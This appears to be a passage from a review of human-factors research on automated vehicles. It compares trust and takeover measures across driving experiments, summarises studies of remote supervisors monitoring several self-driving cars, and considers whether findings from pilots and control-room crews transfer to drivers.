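More information does not necessarily increase passengers' trust. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) compared three amounts of spoken information for blind and sighted people. Average trust was 3.10 with the least information, 3.97 with a medium amount and 3.94 with the most.

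These results should not guide the design of a car whose driver may have to take over. Being calm enough to look away is harmless for a passenger in a Level 4 car, who doesn't need to watch the road, but it may cause a Level 2 driver to miss a pedestrian. The table lists what each of the main driving experiments measured.

| Experiment | Trust or comfort | Understanding or awareness | Driving or intervention |
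|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuo and colleagues | Not measured | Knowledge of the car's limits | Takeovers without a request, crashes |
| Wang and colleagues | Trust, perceived safety | Self-rated awareness | Takeovers without a request |
| *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* | Trust, perceived safety | Not reported | Takeover time, steadiness |
| *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents* | Trust | Not measured | Obeying requests, takeover time, speed, steering |
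| Koo and colleagues | Feelings, acceptance | Not measured | Driving errors |
| Dixon and colleagues | Trust | Understanding | Appropriate reliance |
| Du and colleagues | Trust, preference, anxiety | Not measured | None |

Only the experiments by Matsuo and Wang tested whether drivers intervened when the car gave no warning. Intervening without a warning is the closest equivalent to rejecting wrong advice, because the driver has to notice the error herself.

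### Supervising several cars at once

Remote supervisors divide their attention among cars that mostly need no help. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University had 24 people watch three, five, seven or nine simulated cars. When a car seemed stuck, participants called a separate operator to deal with it. Awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With three, participants tended to micromanage and often called for help unnecessarily.

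According to the paper's abstract, people could handle temporary surges of up to nine cars without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance dropped considerably at nine. Participants took an average of 13 seconds to respond. They said that clear, timely information from the cars helped but that too many messages became distracting.

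*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a later paper from the same study, examines the effect of showing each car's state. Beside each video feed, participants could see how long the car had been stationary and a short reason, such as "Stopped In Congestion". A green border meant that the car was moving, and a red border meant that it might be stuck. The border normally turned amber after ten seconds at a standstill, which meant that the car predicted the stop would be temporary.

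In events where the researchers left out the amber signal, participants called for help more often, whether or not the car needed it. The researchers had expected them to miss cars that needed help. The signal therefore prevented some unnecessary calls but also some necessary ones. Bogg and Birrell think amber reassured participants that the car had registered the delay. Participants may also have learned to expect amber and taken its absence as a sign of a fault.

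The written messages had a stronger influence. Participants called for help 92% of the time when a car's message requested it, and left the car alone 94% of the time when there was no request. Following the messages saves effort if they are right, but a supervisor is most valuable when a car is stuck and fails to detect it. Some of the test cars stayed at a green light or stopped with no reason given. The overall percentages do not show how often participants caught these cases.

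A reason can also go out of date. More than half of the unnecessary calls concerned cars that had stopped to let passengers in or out. These stops took 45 seconds on average, and one participant said that as time passed without further news, the stop began to look like a malfunction. Others suggested a camera inside the car or regular updates on the passengers. The hour-old fog report in Wright's convoy experiment posed a similar problem.

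Bogg and Birrell propose that a car should send a message when all is well and none when it is unsure. This may be risky with many cars on the screen, because a missing message is as easy to overlook as the vanished indicator in Sarter and Woods's simulator. An explicit "unsure" message would be safer, but it would need testing because it could also bring back unnecessary calls.

### How drivers differ from pilots and control room crews

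None of these experiments tested the same explanation on both drivers and professional operators, so whether a finding carries over has to be judged from how driving differs from the operators' work.

| | Pilots and control room crews | Drivers | Effect on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Long, specific to the aircraft or plant, and repeated | A general licence and perhaps a manual | Findings from briefly trained students are more likely to transfer; the gains from the MD-11 labels, which pilots studied first, are less likely to |
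| Time to act | Five seconds for a collision command, often minutes for a plant upset | About ten seconds after a Level 3 request, and less if no request comes | The case for short commands is more likely to transfer; the navigators' gains from studying a system's reasoning are less likely to |
| Second crew member | Usually at least one | None | The benefit of messages that a whole crew can hear and discuss is less likely to transfer |
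| Procedures | Written for many foreseeable problems | Few | The benefit of showing the process itself, which helped turbine operators in events without a procedure, is more likely to transfer |
| Competing tasks | Mostly part of the job, such as radio calls and alarms | Often unrelated, such as a phone call | The distraction that Army aviators experienced with an extra panel is more likely to transfer |
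| Consequences of ignoring a message | Possible review by an employer or regulator, as well as the danger itself | Often none, but possibly a crash within seconds | The finding that many people never open optional explanations is more likely to transfer |

The difference in training probably matters most. An airline can teach its pilots what LATE DESCENT means, but a carmaker cannot assume that a buyer has read the manual, or that someone who borrows the car knows its limits. This favours plain words over technical labels, and short lessons after an event over instruction beforehand. The experiment by Matsuo and colleagues supports such lessons, at least over a single session.

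Competing tasks make the driver's position worse than the table may suggest. A pilot's other work usually keeps her informed about the flight, but a driver watching a film learns nothing about the road from it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which drivers busy with another task reacted more slowly when the car silently stopped keeping to its lane. An explanation on the windscreen cannot help a driver who is looking at her phone, so she first needs a signal that brings her eyes back to the road.

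Remote supervisors resemble control room crews in most of these respects. Their employer can train them, write procedures for common problems, review their decisions and seat a colleague next to them. Findings from nuclear control rooms should therefore transfer better to them than to drivers. These include the finding from the 2009 start-up experiment that extra displays about the automation can accompany poorer monitoring of the plant. A remote supervisor might similarly read the car's message and stop watching its video.
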